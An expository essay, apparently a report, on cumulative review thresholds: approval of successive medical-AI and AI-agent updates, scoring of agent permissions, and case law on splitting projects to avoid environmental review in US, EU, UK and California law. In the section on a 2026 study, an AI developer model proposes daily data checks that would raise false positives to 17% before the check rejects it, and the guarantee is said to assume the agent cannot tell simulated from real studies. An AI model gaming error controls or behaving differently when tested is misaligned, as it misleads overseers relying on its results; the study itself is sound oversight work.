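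A bad update can pass a test by luck, so the policy in the last row also keeps the expected number of bad approvals to at most 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. This makes it slower to accept good updates. When every proposed model was much better than the last, it averaged about 75% sensitivity over the whole period, compared with 77% for the policy that used only the last approved version. Both finished at about 80%.

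These were simulations with a mostly stable patient population. When the researchers let the relative quality of the models change over time, the stricter policy also approved bad updates. They suggested that experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic procedure. A running total would work similarly, except that the experts would return once enough change had accumulated.

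For some medical AI, China's medical-device regulator measures change against the last registered version. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, it requires a new submission if retraining on new data causes a statistically significant difference in performance from that version. Small changes made since the last registration are therefore counted together. But a small test may miss a real difference, and each new registration resets the baseline. If reviewers accept a slightly worse version each time, performance can still decline over successive reviews. Comparing each new version with every version approved so far would guard against that.

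Later papers address other ways that bad updates can be approved. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) examines approval when the data change over time, which the earlier guarantees did not cover. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) considers developers who choose their next update after seeing how the last one did on the same test data, and so may fit the software to the test instead of improving it.

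*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) applies similar ideas to agents that analyse data. If a bad version has probability p of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one of n bad versions passes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 5%, this is about 40% after 10 versions and 92% after 50. A test strict enough for one update is therefore too lenient for a long series.

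Their solution is a fixed budget for mistakes over the agent's lifetime. Each update gets a smaller share of the budget than the one before, in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. These shares have a finite sum even if the updates never end, so the total risk of approving a bad version stays below a set level, which was 0.5% in the experiments. Each version is also tested on newly simulated data, so the developer cannot tailor it to an old test.

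Sun and colleagues tried this on two agents, one that decides whether two drug products are equivalent and one that decides whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. The target was a false-positive rate of at most 5%, where a false positive means wrongly declaring equivalence or launching a useless feature. The rate reached 9.8% for the first agent and 18.3% for the second without checks, but never exceeded 4.5% with them. The checked agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that ideal selection of updates would have achieved, so they lost fairly little usefulness.

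In one run, the developer proposed checking the shopping data every day, which would have raised the false-positive rate to 17%. The procedure rejected this, and the developer then proposed a safer rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence. The guarantee covers only the situations the researchers simulated, and assumes that the agent cannot tell a simulated study from a real one. It also requires a measurable error rate, which a company may not have for something like an agent's judgement about a supplier.

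Sun and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 raised a data-analysis agent's false-positive rate from 8.2% to 78%. A company that scored every change of model at 6, as in the invoice example, would have badly underestimated this single step.

### Adding up unlike permissions

A critic could object that scores for different permissions cannot be added. Sending email and making payments each scored 6, but it is unclear what their sum of 12 measures. The scores may show only which changes are bigger, not by how much.

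The choice of scores affects when reviews happen. Suppose the company keeps the same ranking but replaces the scores 3, 4, 5 and 6 with 1, 2, 3 and 9. The eight changes now total 39 instead of 40, and still none reaches 10 alone. But the reviews fall at steps 3, 5 and 7 instead of 3, 6 and 8, so the agent starts working overnight without a new review.

A threshold on each step has a similar problem, since it judges email and payments against the same number. Adding scores requires a better scale than comparing them does, because the sizes of the gaps between scores have to be meaningful. But a company can use a rough scale to decide when to review an agent again without treating the total as a measurement of risk. It can also guard against a bad scale by giving every change at least 1 point. With a threshold of 10, a new review would then be triggered after at most ten changes, even if the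 scores were inaccurate.

Another option is to keep separate totals. Feng and colleagues gave sensitivity and specificity separate margins, so a large gain in one could not make up for a large loss in the other. A company could count payment limits in dollars, unattended work in hours and data access by the number of sensitive systems, and require a review when any total reaches its threshold. This avoids an artificial common unit, but the agent can come close to all three thresholds at once without triggering a review.

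Combination rules need no unit of measurement, because a reviewer only checks whether the agent has every permission in a dangerous set. But they do not replace a running total. Raising a payment limit from $500 to $50,000 in small steps adds no new kind of permission, so a combination rule would not trigger a review.

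## When several projects count as one: the American rule against segmentation

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), enacted in 1970, requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they carry out, fund or permit it. The law therefore also covers private projects that need a federal permit, such as a gas pipeline. If a project would significantly affect the environment, the agency must write a detailed environmental impact statement, which also compares the project with alternatives. The agency usually starts with a shorter environmental assessment to find out whether the effects would be significant. If it finds that they would not, the review ends there. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, give the normal time limits as one year for an assessment and two years for a full statement.

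Significance therefore works as a review threshold, which gives developers and agencies a reason to divide a project into parts that each fall below it. *Thomas v. Peterson* (Hapke, 1985), an article named after the court case it analyses, mentions a New Jersey wetlands development that was deliberately split in half to avoid a full statement. A federal court still upheld a finding of no significant impact for the first half.

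Most courts have been less tolerant, and they developed a rule against segmentation to stop this. The rule has limited force even when a challenger wins, because NEPA requires agencies to study harm but not to avoid it. An agency that loses has to do a wider study, but it can then approve the same project.

### Proposals pending together

Judges at first had two ways to decide how much an agency should study at once. One was to ask whether the first steps would commit the agency to the rest. In 1973 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ordered a single environmental impact statement for the government's whole breeder reactor programme, because the early investments were so large that officials could no longer judge the later ones with an open mind.

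The other test, which came from highway cases, was whether a project had independent utility, meaning that it would be worth carrying out even without the related ones. Iowa had a 20-year plan for nearly 2,000 miles of highway and applied for federal money for seven of them. Opponents wanted a statement on the entire plan. The appeals court thought that a study of such a tentative plan would be costly and tell officials little, but that a study of one short piece would miss the combined effects. It decided that the statement should cover a segment with independent utility, and that even the 14-mile segment chosen by the trial judge was too short to qualify.

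Hapke argues that the result could depend on which test a court chose. One appeals court required a joint environmental impact statement for a series of timber sales, although each sale was arguably worthwhile alone. Another let the government study a dam separately from later plans for half of the reservoir's water, because the dam made sense without them.

The U.S. Supreme Court took up the question in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). The Sierra Club and other environmental groups wanted one impact statement for all coal development in the Northern Great Plains, which covers parts of Wyoming, Montana and the Dakotas. The Interior Department had written statements on particular mining plans and on its national coal-leasing programme, but it had no plan for the region. The Court held that without a regional plan there was nothing to analyse in a regional statement, because nobody could predict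 how much mining would take place and there was no proposal to compare with alternatives.

The Court did accept part of the groups' argument. When an agency has several proposals before it at the same time, and their effects on a region would add up or reinforce one another, it must consider them together. But deciding which proposals are related closely enough takes technical expertise, so the Court left that to the agency unless a challenger showed that its choice was arbitrary, which the Sierra Club had not done. According to the government, the region had only 30 active or proposed mines in 90,000 square miles, and few were within 50 miles of another.

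Under *Kleppe*, projects that an agency is only contemplating do not count. The Court expected later reviews to make up for this, because if a contemplated mine were formally proposed, its impact statement would describe an environment already affected by earlier mines. The baseline therefore moves with each approval, as it did in the simulations where medical software slowly got worse. The decision also gives officials a reason to delay formally proposing a plan.

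Justice Marshall, dissenting in part, objected that judges could now step in only after an agency had made its basic decision. He thought that ordering an impact statement at that point would encourage the agency to justify what it had already chosen.

### A logging road and its timber

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, issued binding regulations on which actions an agency had to assess together. The most important category was "connected actions". Two actions were connected in any of these cases:

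- one automatically triggered the other, and the other might need an impact statement;
- one could not or would not go ahead unless the other happened first or at the same time;
- both were interdependent parts of a larger action and depended on it for their justification.

Agencies also had to consider together any proposals whose combined effects were significant, and any actions whose similarities, such as timing or location, made a joint study useful.

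The Ninth Circuit's *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) was the first appeals decision to interpret these categories. The US Forest Service planned a gravel road into Jersey Jack, a roadless area of a national forest in Idaho, so that buyers could reach the timber. It assessed the road alone, found no significant impact and approved it in February 1981. By the end of June 1982 it had also approved two timber sales, after a separate assessment of each found no significant impact. None of the assessments considered the road and the logging together. The US Fish and Wildlife Service had warned that assessing the projects separately could overlook damage to rivers and to the recovery of wolves.

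The court ruled that the road and the timber sales were connected. The loggers could not reach the trees without the road, and the Forest Service would not have built the road without the logging. Timber was the only significant benefit in the agency's own cost-benefit analysis.

The Forest Service replied that the sales were too uncertain to study. Hapke recounts that the court answered that sales certain enough to justify the road were certain enough to assess. The ruling closed a loophole left open by *Kleppe*, which let an agency use a future project to justify the present one while calling the future project too speculative to review.

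The order of events also worried the court. A joint study might have concluded that logging was a bad idea, but once the road existed, it would tip the decision strongly towards selling the timber. The Forest Service therefore had to write one statement covering the road and the timber sales before it could approve the road. The court did not rule out the road, and it rejected a separate argument that the Forest Service could not lawfully build a road costing more than the timber was worth.

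### A subway cut from 18.6 miles to four

The Idaho road was nearly useless without the logging. A case is harder to decide when the first stage would be useful alone, as in the D.C. Circuit's *Taxpayers Watchdog, Inc. v. Stanley* (1987). Los Angeles had planned an 18.6-mile subway and completed a full impact statement for it. In 1984 the federal government cut its funding for local transit, so the transit authority proposed to build only the first four miles. The federal transit agency assessed this section separately and found no significant impact.

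The plan changed again in 1985 after a methane explosion several miles beyond the end of the four-mile section, in an area the longer line would have crossed. Congress refused to fund any part of the subway unless the authority promised not to tunnel through the danger zone. The authority dropped the old route and began to consider four new ones, all starting with the same four miles. Taxpayers Watchdog, a group opposed to the subway, sued to stop about $225 million in federal money. It argued that the four miles were still the first leg of a longer line and that officials should review the whole line first.

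The court considered four factors, drawn from earlier cases. An agency may review a segment separately if the segment:

- has logical end points;
- has substantial independent utility;
- does not rule out alternatives for what comes later;
- does not irretrievably commit federal money to closely related projects.

The four-mile segment met every criterion. It connected the main railway station, the business district and several bus routes, and would cut the time needed to cross the district by a quarter. With four possible extensions, the choice of route was still open. Any extension would also need its own environmental review before it could receive federal money.

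The court accepted that the city had always intended the four miles to be the start of something larger. So a larger plan does not by itself make its parts a single project. There was also little sign of evasion. The authority had shortened the line because money ran out, and the government had already studied the entire original route.

Before ruling for the government, the trial judge had temporarily blocked the money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Metro Rail Funds Put on Temporary Hold by U.S. Judge*, she feared that a later study might favour having no subway at all, after the city had already built a "white elephant". Independent utility partly answers this fear, because if a short line is useful alone, officials can reject the extension without wasting what they spent on the first stage.

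### Four upgrades to one pipeline

The challengers won in the D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014). The commission (FERC) licenses gas pipelines that cross state lines. One of them, owned by Tennessee Gas Pipeline, carries gas from western Pennsylvania to New Jersey. Its eastern part had been almost entirely 24-inch pipe since the 1950s. Between 2010 and 2013, the company carried out four projects to lay a 30-inch pipe alongside the old one and join the two into one system. Together, the projects upgraded almost 200 miles of continuous pipeline.

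| Project | Dates | New pipe |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Line Project | Approved May 2010, finished November 2011 | About 130 miles, in eight sections |
| Northeast Supply Diversification Project | Application November 2010 | 6.8 miles, in one section |
| Northeast Upgrade Project | Application March 2011, approved May 2012 | 40 miles, in five sections |
| MPP Project | Application December 2011 | 7.9 miles, in one section |

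The 300 Line Project left seven gaps where gas still flowed only through the old pipe. The three later projects filled all seven.

FERC reviewed the projects separately. When it assessed the Northeast Upgrade, it ignored the other three and found no significant impact. Yet the company was still building the 300 Line Project during part of that review, and it applied for the other two projects before FERC approved the upgrade. The Delaware Riverkeeper Network and two other environmental groups sued. They said the upgrade alone had cleared 265 acres of forest and the four projects together had permanently deforested 628 acres.

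The court held that FERC had unlawfully segmented its review. The projects were connected actions under the CEQ regulations, which FERC had not cited in its defence. FERC relied instead on the factors from *Taxpayers Watchdog*, but the court found that those did not justify the segmentation either.

FERC could not explain why one project ended and the next began where they did. It argued only that no end point was more logical than any other. The court pointed out that this reasoning would have let FERC approve the pipeline in one-mile, hundred-yard or even one-foot sections. Gas entered the eastern part of the line at one end and flowed through every new section to reach New Jersey. No customer took gas from the Northeast Upgrade alone.

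FERC cited customers' contracts for the extra capacity as evidence of independent utility. But FERC's own policy required a company to line up customers before any expansion, so a company could have produced such contracts even for a hundred-yard section. The projects were also linked financially, because the company priced the upgrade using the combined costs of the upgrade and the 300 Line Project. FERC itself had noted that the earlier work made the later capacity much cheaper to add.

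The Northeast Upgrade benefited from what was already there. The 300 Line Project's 130 miles of pipe added 350,000 dekatherms a day (a dekatherm is roughly 1,000 cubic feet of gas). The Northeast Upgrade's 40 miles added 636,000, about six times as much per mile. Both projects also improved the stations that compress the gas, so new pipe does not account for the whole difference. The court explained that each additional length of pipe or unit of compression brings a larger gain as the system grows. Anyone judging the projects by length would have underestimated the later one, just as someone using a fixed score can underestimate what an AI agent gains from its latest permission.

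The court also relied heavily on timing. It said that if the 300 Line Project had gone into service ten years earlier, the gap would have supported treating the Northeast Upgrade as independent. Such a gap is reasonable evidence, since a company that runs a pipeline for a decade without extending it has shown that the pipeline is useful alone. But this also gives a developer who waits between projects a better chance of separate reviews, even if the finished pipeline and the damage to the forest are the same.

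The company said it had not foreseen the later upgrades when it started the first. The court replied that this might be true but did not matter, because FERC could see the connection by the time it reviewed the Northeast Upgrade. The challengers therefore did not have to prove that anyone had divided the work to avoid scrutiny, which would have been difficult.

FERC also argued that the groups should have objected during its review of the 300 Line Project. The court was not persuaded, because FERC and the company both said they had not known about the later projects at the time. Challengers can easily end up objecting too early or too late. Under *Kleppe*, a challenge is too early if the later projects are only ideas, but by the time the developer applies for approval of them, it may have built much of the line.

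Judge Brown raised this problem in a separate opinion. Because several of the projects were already complete, she thought a finding of segmentation could in practice lead only to a more thorough study of the projects' cumulative effects, which the court had ordered anyway. She would have decided the case on cumulative effects alone and avoided what she called the "murky waters" of judging segmentation in hindsight. Judge Silberman joined the majority because of its emphasis on timing, but thought Brown had a good point. The court sent the case back to FERC for more analysis, but that analysis could not restore the forest that had been lost.

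Rigney (2015) argues in *Clogging the Pipeline* that the court should have deferred to FERC because the projects satisfied the *Taxpayers Watchdog* factors. Rigney also warns that wider reviews will delay pipelines while the country is trying to expand its gas supply.

### Roads that help one another

FERC's best precedent was the D.C. Circuit's *Coalition on Sensible Transportation, Inc. v. Dole* (1987), about a plan to widen some 16 miles of Interstate 270 north of Washington. Officials assessed the widening together with changes to five interchanges. They used separate reviews for several other interchanges and for a short road linking I-270 to the Beltway, Washington's ring road. Opponents argued that these were all one project, because the interchanges would help traffic move along I-270.

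The court rejected this argument. In a highway network, every road makes others more useful, so no project would count as independent if mutual benefit were enough to join projects. The proper test was whether a project would serve a significant purpose even if officials never built the related one. The interchanges would relieve local congestion even if I-270 were never widened, and widening I-270 would also relieve congestion on its own.

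The court also gave less weight to end points in a city, where traffic enters and leaves at many points. The opponents thought the project should have extended to the Beltway, but 45% of the traffic on I-270 neither started nor finished there. The D.C. Circuit later explained that the pipeline in *Delaware Riverkeeper* was different because it had no branches and all its gas travelled between the same two ends.

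The opponents also complained that widening I-270 would limit the choices available for later roads. The court replied that every road does this to some degree, and that it matters only when one project effectively commits officials to another. It described two ways this might happen. First, officials might build something that makes no sense without a second project. Even then, they should not go ahead with the second project just to vindicate the first, because the money already spent is gone either way. Second, the first project could make the second much better value. If officials widen half of a two-lane road between two cities, widening the other half may become such good value that they are certain to approve it.

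The half-widened road helps explain *Thomas v. Peterson*. The Ninth Circuit had reasoned that the Forest Service could recover most of the road's cost only by selling timber, but on the D.C. Circuit's view, money already spent on the road should not influence a later sale. A better reason for reviewing the road and the timber sales together is that once the road is built, a sale no longer has to cover the cost of reaching the trees, so logging that was not worthwhile before could look profitable. Similarly, the Northeast Upgrade was a bargain because the 300 Line Project had already done the more expensive work.

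The I-270 test also gives Rigney some support. With the 300 Line Project in place, the Northeast Upgrade would probably have added useful capacity even if the company had never built the two short sections. The upgrade depended heavily on the 300 Line Project, but the reverse is less clear, because the company had committed to those first 130 miles before it applied to build anything else. A later project can depend on an earlier one without the earlier one depending on it, so a reviewer may correctly call the first project independent when considering it alone, then correctly call a later one part of the same undertaking.

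### The law since 2025

The rule is now weaker than it was in 2014. In February 2025 CEQ withdrew all its NEPA regulations, including the definition of connected actions, after President Trump revoked the executive order that had authorised them. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues at the law firm Latham & Watkins report that the withdrawal became final in January 2026.

Agencies must still follow NEPA itself, court decisions and their own rules, some of which also restrict splitting projects. The Federal Highway Administration requires a road project to connect logical end points, be a reasonable expense even if no other improvements are made in the area, and leave open the alternatives for other improvements. Kranz and Perls cited this rule as an explicit prohibition on segmentation in June 2025, but CEQ had already told agencies to revise their rules within a year.

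The withdrawal removes part of the basis for *Delaware Riverkeeper*, because the court had said an agency should start from the regulations when deciding how much to review. The factors from *Taxpayers Watchdog* are more likely to survive, because courts were already using independent utility in highway cases before CEQ issued its regulations in 1978.

Three months after CEQ's withdrawal, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the reading of NEPA itself in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, had written a full impact statement on the line but had not analysed in detail the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The D.C. Circuit ruled that this violated NEPA. The Supreme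 Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

The Court held that an agency does not have to study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place from the one it is approving. It also told judges to defer to agencies on how far a review should extend. In a passage that the American College of Environmental Lawyers quotes, the Court said judges should not "micromanage" such choices if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

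The ruling makes an exception for projects so interrelated, and so close in time and place, that they form a single project within the agency's authority. The Court's example was a housing development built next to a ski resort at the same time as the resort. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025), which is otherwise hostile to the ruling, calls this exception a potentially significant caveat. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Decision in Seven County* concludes that agencies and developers still need to watch for segmentation claims.

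It is unclear how much protection the exception gives. Kranz and Perls explain that judges decide for themselves whether an agency has authority over a second project, because that is a question of law. Whether two projects are separate in time and place is a question of fact, so judges must defer to the agency, even though it is the one accused of splitting the project. Kranz and Perls warn that this deference could blur the line between separate projects and a single project unlawfully divided.

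The Utah railway looks much like the logging road in *Thomas v. Peterson*, since its undisputed purpose was to expand oil production. But the Forest Service controlled both the road and the timber sales, while the Board had no power over drilling or refining. *Thomas* may therefore still be good law where one agency approves every part, although a project whose parts fall under different legal authorities is now harder to challenge.

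Challengers have done badly since *Seven County*. In *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, Danko, Hernandez and Wagner found four appeals court decisions on segmentation from 2025, three of them issued after that ruling, and the agencies won all four. In two of the three later cases, FERC had reviewed a gas pipeline without a related facility, which in one case was a gas turbine at a power plant. The courts allowed this because FERC had no authority over the facility.

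The remaining case, *Gas Transmission Northwest v. FERC*, was closer to *Delaware Riverkeeper* because both parts were work on a gas pipeline. FERC had reviewed the pipeline's expansion without counting already-approved replacement compressors. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed with FERC that the replacements were independent projects and not a first phase of the expansion. O'Connor and colleagues add a 2026 case in which the Ninth Circuit allowed the Forest Service to leave a separate housing development out of its review of a mine.

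Courts have also extended the new deference to short environmental assessments. According to O'Connor and colleagues, the Eighth Circuit held that it applies even more strongly to assessments than to full statements, because assessments are meant to be concise. This matters for segmentation because a developer who splits a project usually hopes the review will end with a short assessment.

These rulings are too few to show that a segmentation claim can no longer succeed, and agencies had a strong record before *Seven County*. Danko and colleagues count 18 NEPA cases in the Supreme Court, and the agencies won all of them. None of the four appeals in 2025 involved a developer filling in the gaps of a single line within a few years. The Tennessee Gas upgrades would fit the Court's exception fairly well, because they ran along one pipeline, overlapped in time and all needed FERC's approval. FERC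 lost in 2014 partly because it gave no reason for dividing the work where it did, and an agency still has to explain its choices reasonably. If FERC offered a plausible reason today, it might win on the same facts.

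## Extensions and later phases in European, British and Californian law

American judges developed the rule against segmentation mainly in disputes over new projects. European Union law has separate rules for changes to existing projects, although the original 1985 law barely mentioned such changes. According to the European Commission's *Commission notice regarding application of the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive* (2021), legislators added a rule in 1997 for changes that may do significant harm, and another in 2003 that made an assessment compulsory for the largest changes. Britain kept the EU's system when it left the Union. California's courts have dealt with later phases of a project under the state's own statute.

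### The EU's two lists

The current law, the European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), sorts projects into two lists. Projects on the first list always need an environmental assessment before the authorities can approve them. Many entries have a size threshold, such as 10 kilometres for a new four-lane road, 2,100 metres for an airport runway, or 85,000 birds for a broiler chicken farm. The second list covers smaller projects and other types of project. Each country decides which of these need an assessment by examining them one at a time (screening), setting its own thresholds, or both.

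A change to a project on the first list needs an assessment if the change "in itself" meets the threshold, so the threshold applies to each step separately. Suppose a farm with 100,000 chickens adds room for 50,000 more, and later for another 50,000. The farm has doubled in size, but neither extension reaches the threshold.

The second list partly closes this gap because it includes any other change that may have significant adverse effects. When the authority screens one of the farm's extensions, it must consider the size of the whole project and its combined effects with other existing or approved projects, so a small extension can need an assessment because of what is already there. But this depends on the authority's judgement, whereas a running total would trigger a review automatically.

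The 2014 text was still the current version in 2026, according to the European Union's legal database.

### Irish forests and bogs

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can review the thresholds that countries set for themselves. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the European Commission, which enforces EU law, challenged Ireland's thresholds of 50 hectares for peat extraction, 70 for planting new forests and 100 for reclaiming land.

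The forest rule already used a limited running total, which included any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. However, several developers could each plant 70 hectares side by side and together cover a whole conservation site without an assessment. One developer could also plant 70 hectares, wait until the three years had passed and plant 70 more.

The Commission also gave examples from the other two categories. A company began extracting peat at Clonfinane Bog in 1994 on an area below the threshold. Nobody asked whether the extraction needed an assessment until 1996, when the works covered more than 50 hectares. In the Burren, a limestone landscape rich in rare plants and archaeological remains, a survey found 59 newly reclaimed sites that nobody had assessed. They covered 256 hectares in total.

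The Court found two faults in the Irish thresholds. They were based only on size, although planting even a small forest on a living bog can destroy it. They also did nothing to stop developers from splitting projects. The Court held that a country may not set a threshold that in practice exempts every project of a certain type, unless all the exempt projects together are unlikely to have significant effects. Ireland did not deny that it had never required an assessment for peat extraction, even though machines had turned extraction into an industry.

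Ireland then lowered the thresholds for forests and peat, as Land Portal records, but the European Commission later took Ireland back to the Court over peat extraction without the required assessments. In a separate case about peat cutting on protected sites, an adviser to the CJEU (2026) gave an opinion on further Commission complaints, including that Ireland had failed to enforce the assessment rules there.

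### A ring road in 15 parts and an airport in two

Madrid's city council approved works on almost all of the M-30 ring road as 15 separate projects. Regional rules required an assessment for works on more than five kilometres of road. Only one of the projects exceeded that length, although together they far exceeded it. By some estimates, the scheme would increase traffic by nearly 25%. The council said it wanted to reduce congestion and accidents, and argued that the directive did not apply to urban roads because neither of its lists mentioned them.

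The CJEU rejected this argument in *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008). It also held that rebuilding an existing road can amount to constructing a new one, and that expected environmental benefits do not exempt a project from assessment. It left the Spanish court to decide whether the 15 projects belonged together, based in particular on how close and similar they were and how they affected one another. These criteria differ from the American test of independent utility, because a tunnel that is useful on its own, by relieving one congested stretch, could still be part of a larger scheme. The ruling did little for people living beside the M-30, because the road was almost complete by then, according to Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment*.

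Salzburg's airport grew in stages. Its operator applied for a second terminal in 2002, received permission in 2003 and opened it soon afterwards. In 2004 it applied to expand onto about 210,000 square metres of land for warehouses, hangars, parking and aircraft stands. Neither stage involved the runway. Austrian law required the authorities to consider an assessment only if a change would add at least 20,000 take-offs and landings a year, and these changes would not.

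An Austrian environmental tribunal nevertheless ordered an assessment of both the planned expansion and the terminal already in use. The CJEU's *Salzburger Flughafen GmbH v Umweltsenat* (2013) held the threshold unlawful because changes to small and medium-sized airports would never reach it in practice and because it ignored how many people lived nearby. The Court left the Austrian judges to decide whether the terminal and the expansion needed a joint assessment, but confirmed that one could be necessary to prevent splitting.

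A later extension can therefore bring an earlier one back into review, whereas under *Kleppe* the earlier one would be part of the baseline.

The Salzburg ruling also means that a developer cannot safely rely on a national threshold. If the threshold is unlawful, the authorities must examine each project individually, even if the developer followed national law. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice rules on criteria that determine requirement to assess* describes a later ruling, about a hotel and ice rink planned in Vienna's historic centre, in which the Court again restricted thresholds based on size alone.

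### Growth without building work

An airport can become busier without any new construction. Brussels airport had operated for decades before Flemish law began requiring it to have an environmental permit in 1999. In 2004 the Flemish authorities renewed the permit without an assessment, but refused to let the airport expand onto more land. The Brussels region and a group of residents challenged the renewal.

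In *Brussels Hoofdstedelijk Gewest and Others v Vlaams Gewest* (2011), the CJEU held that a "project" must involve works or some other physical change to the site. Renewing a permit does not physically change the site, so it did not require an assessment. Some of the challengers pointed out that the Court had once treated mechanical cockle fishing as a project, although it involves no construction. The Court replied that cockle fishing physically changes the sea bed, much like mining.

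The Court left open the challengers' claim that the airport had carried out building works since the directive took effect and that nobody had assessed them. If that was true, the permit might be the final stage in approving those works, and the Belgian court would have to ensure an assessment took place before the authorities granted it. Under this ruling, past works, but not past growth in use, can add up until they need an assessment.

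The Irish case had already raised the same problem with sheep farming. The Commission said that intensive grazing had badly damaged 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland. Ireland replied that it would be absurd to make farmers seek consent whenever they wanted more sheep. The Court accepted that sheep farming had grown without restraint and might harm the environment, but found that the Commission had not shown it to be a "project".

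Growth in use cannot by itself trigger an assessment, but it becomes an effect to study once someone proposes building work. In a case about Liège airport, the CJEU (2008) held that an authority assessing works meant to accommodate more flights has to take the extra flights into account.

In 2019 the Court considered a case involving both, at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium. Belgium had extended the working life of two reactors by ten years, which required about €700 million of upgrades. According to the European Commission, the Court treated the extension and the upgrades as one project because they could not be separated, and found the risks comparable to those when the reactors first started. The Commission concludes that a series of minor upgrades can also form one project if they are inextricably linked, even if each would be harmless alone.

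Requiring physical work makes practical sense because construction has a starting date and usually needs permission, whereas traffic may grow by a few flights a week, with no obvious moment for a review. But people under the flight path hear the same noise whether or not the airport has built anything. A company that reviews an AI agent only when its permissions change would similarly miss an agent doing more with the permissions it already has.

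When a permit expires, the authorities can review growth in use again. Brussels Airport needed a new permit in 2024 and says that independent experts assessed its environmental impact, even though it had not asked for more runway capacity. The permit limited the airport to 240,000 flights a year. In July 2025 a Flemish tribunal annulled the permit because Flanders had not followed the procedure that EU law requires before a government restricts flights, according to Brussels Airport's *Environmental permit*. The Brussels Times' *Stricter environmental permit for Brussels Airport cancelled* reports that the airport must still operate under the annulled permit's terms and that the Flemish government has until July 2029 to issue a new one. A government can limit use directly, but other laws may restrict how it does so.

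### One project or two in British law

British judges distinguish between one project in several parts and two projects whose effects add up. The distinction affects how much a developer has to study. In *Larkfleet* (2015), Lord Justice Sales explained that an authority may need less information about the combined effects of two projects than if it treated them as one. This gives a developer a reason to present one project as two. But he also accepted that developers may properly propose separate projects at different times, even if the projects affect one another.

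*Larkfleet* concerned a housing development and a link road. The Court of Appeal held that they were two projects, because the road was needed as part of a town bypass whether or not anyone built the houses. In *Burridge* (2013), it treated a biomass plant and a heat and power plant as one project, because an underground gas pipe linked them and each depended on the other.

In *Wingfield* (2019), Mrs Justice Lang drew a list of factors from the earlier cases:

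- whether the same person owns or promotes both developments;
- whether the same committee decides both applications on the same day, using reports that refer to each other;
- whether one development could not function without the other;
- whether each development is justified on its own merits and would go ahead without the other.

The first three factors suggest a single project, while the fourth suggests separate ones. The list is not exhaustive, and the planning authority decides how much weight to give each factor. A court can intervene if the authority acts irrationally or makes a legal error.

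The Court of Appeal found such an error in a case about Ashchurch, near Tewkesbury in western England. Tewkesbury's council wanted to build a bridge over a railway so that developers could reach land for new housing. Its draft plan included about 3,180 homes in the first phase. The government offered £8.1 million for the bridge, and in return the council promised to use its best endeavours to deliver at least 826 homes. Because the money was available only for a limited time, the council applied for permission for the bridge alone, which local people called "the bridge to nowhere". The application did not include the homes or even a road across the bridge.

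The council found that the bridge alone was unlikely to have significant environmental effects and did not require an assessment. Officials then told the planning committee to count the benefits of the future housing but not the harm it might do. The committee approved the bridge by ten votes to seven. The High Court upheld the approval in 2022, but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in February 2023. Some summaries of the case mention only the High Court ruling.

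Lady Justice Andrews (2023), in *R (Ashchurch RPC) v Tewksbury BC*, found it irrational to count the benefits of the housing while ignoring its harms. She also held that the council had never considered whether the bridge was an integral part of a larger project. The council argued that there was no larger project yet, because the housing plan was only a draft and nobody had applied to build the homes. Andrews replied that the council had confused what the project is with what effects it will have. Uncertainty about the homes made their effects harder to assess, but did not make the bridge a separate project. Otherwise a developer could hide its plans for a large development and submit them in pieces.

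According to O'Grady, a barrister who summarised the case, three reasons could not justify treating the bridge as separate: the difficulty of assessing the wider development, the plan's lack of formal status, and the prospect of later assessments. The last is especially tempting for a reviewer because each later phase probably will receive its own assessment, but the bridge would already be built by then.

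The Court of Appeal cancelled the permission and sent the application back to the council. It said there was strong evidence that the bridge and the housing were one project, but left the council to decide. The ruling goes further than *Kleppe*, because a draft plan could be enough to treat them as one project at Ashchurch, where the bridge had no other purpose.

In 2024 the UK Supreme Court overturned *Finch*, an earlier ruling that Andrews had cited, but that dispute was about which effects a developer has to assess, not what counts as one project. The Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023 may lead to a larger change, because it gives ministers the power to replace the current assessments with "environmental outcomes reports".

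### Later phases in California

The California Environmental Quality Act applies to projects that state and local agencies carry out or approve. If a project may have significant effects, the agency has to write an environmental impact report. In *Laurel Heights Improvement Association v. Regents of the University of California* (1988), the California Supreme Court decided when that report has to cover later phases of a project.

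The University of California, San Francisco, was moving pharmacy researchers into a building in a residential neighbourhood. It could use only about 100,000 of the building's 354,000 square feet at first, because a state agency was renting other space there. The university expected to take over the rest later, but its report assessed only the first move. Neighbours sued because they were worried about toxic chemicals from the laboratories.

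The Court held that a report must analyse a future expansion if the expansion is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the first project and is significant enough that it will likely change the scope or nature of that project or its environmental effects.

The university's plans met both conditions. It had openly said that it would occupy the whole building, which would more than triple its space. The university argued that it had not yet decided exactly how to use the rest, but the Court replied that the university could still describe the likely effects in general terms. The Court ordered a new report but let the researchers who had already moved in stay. The university's new report covered the whole building, and the Court upheld it in 1993.

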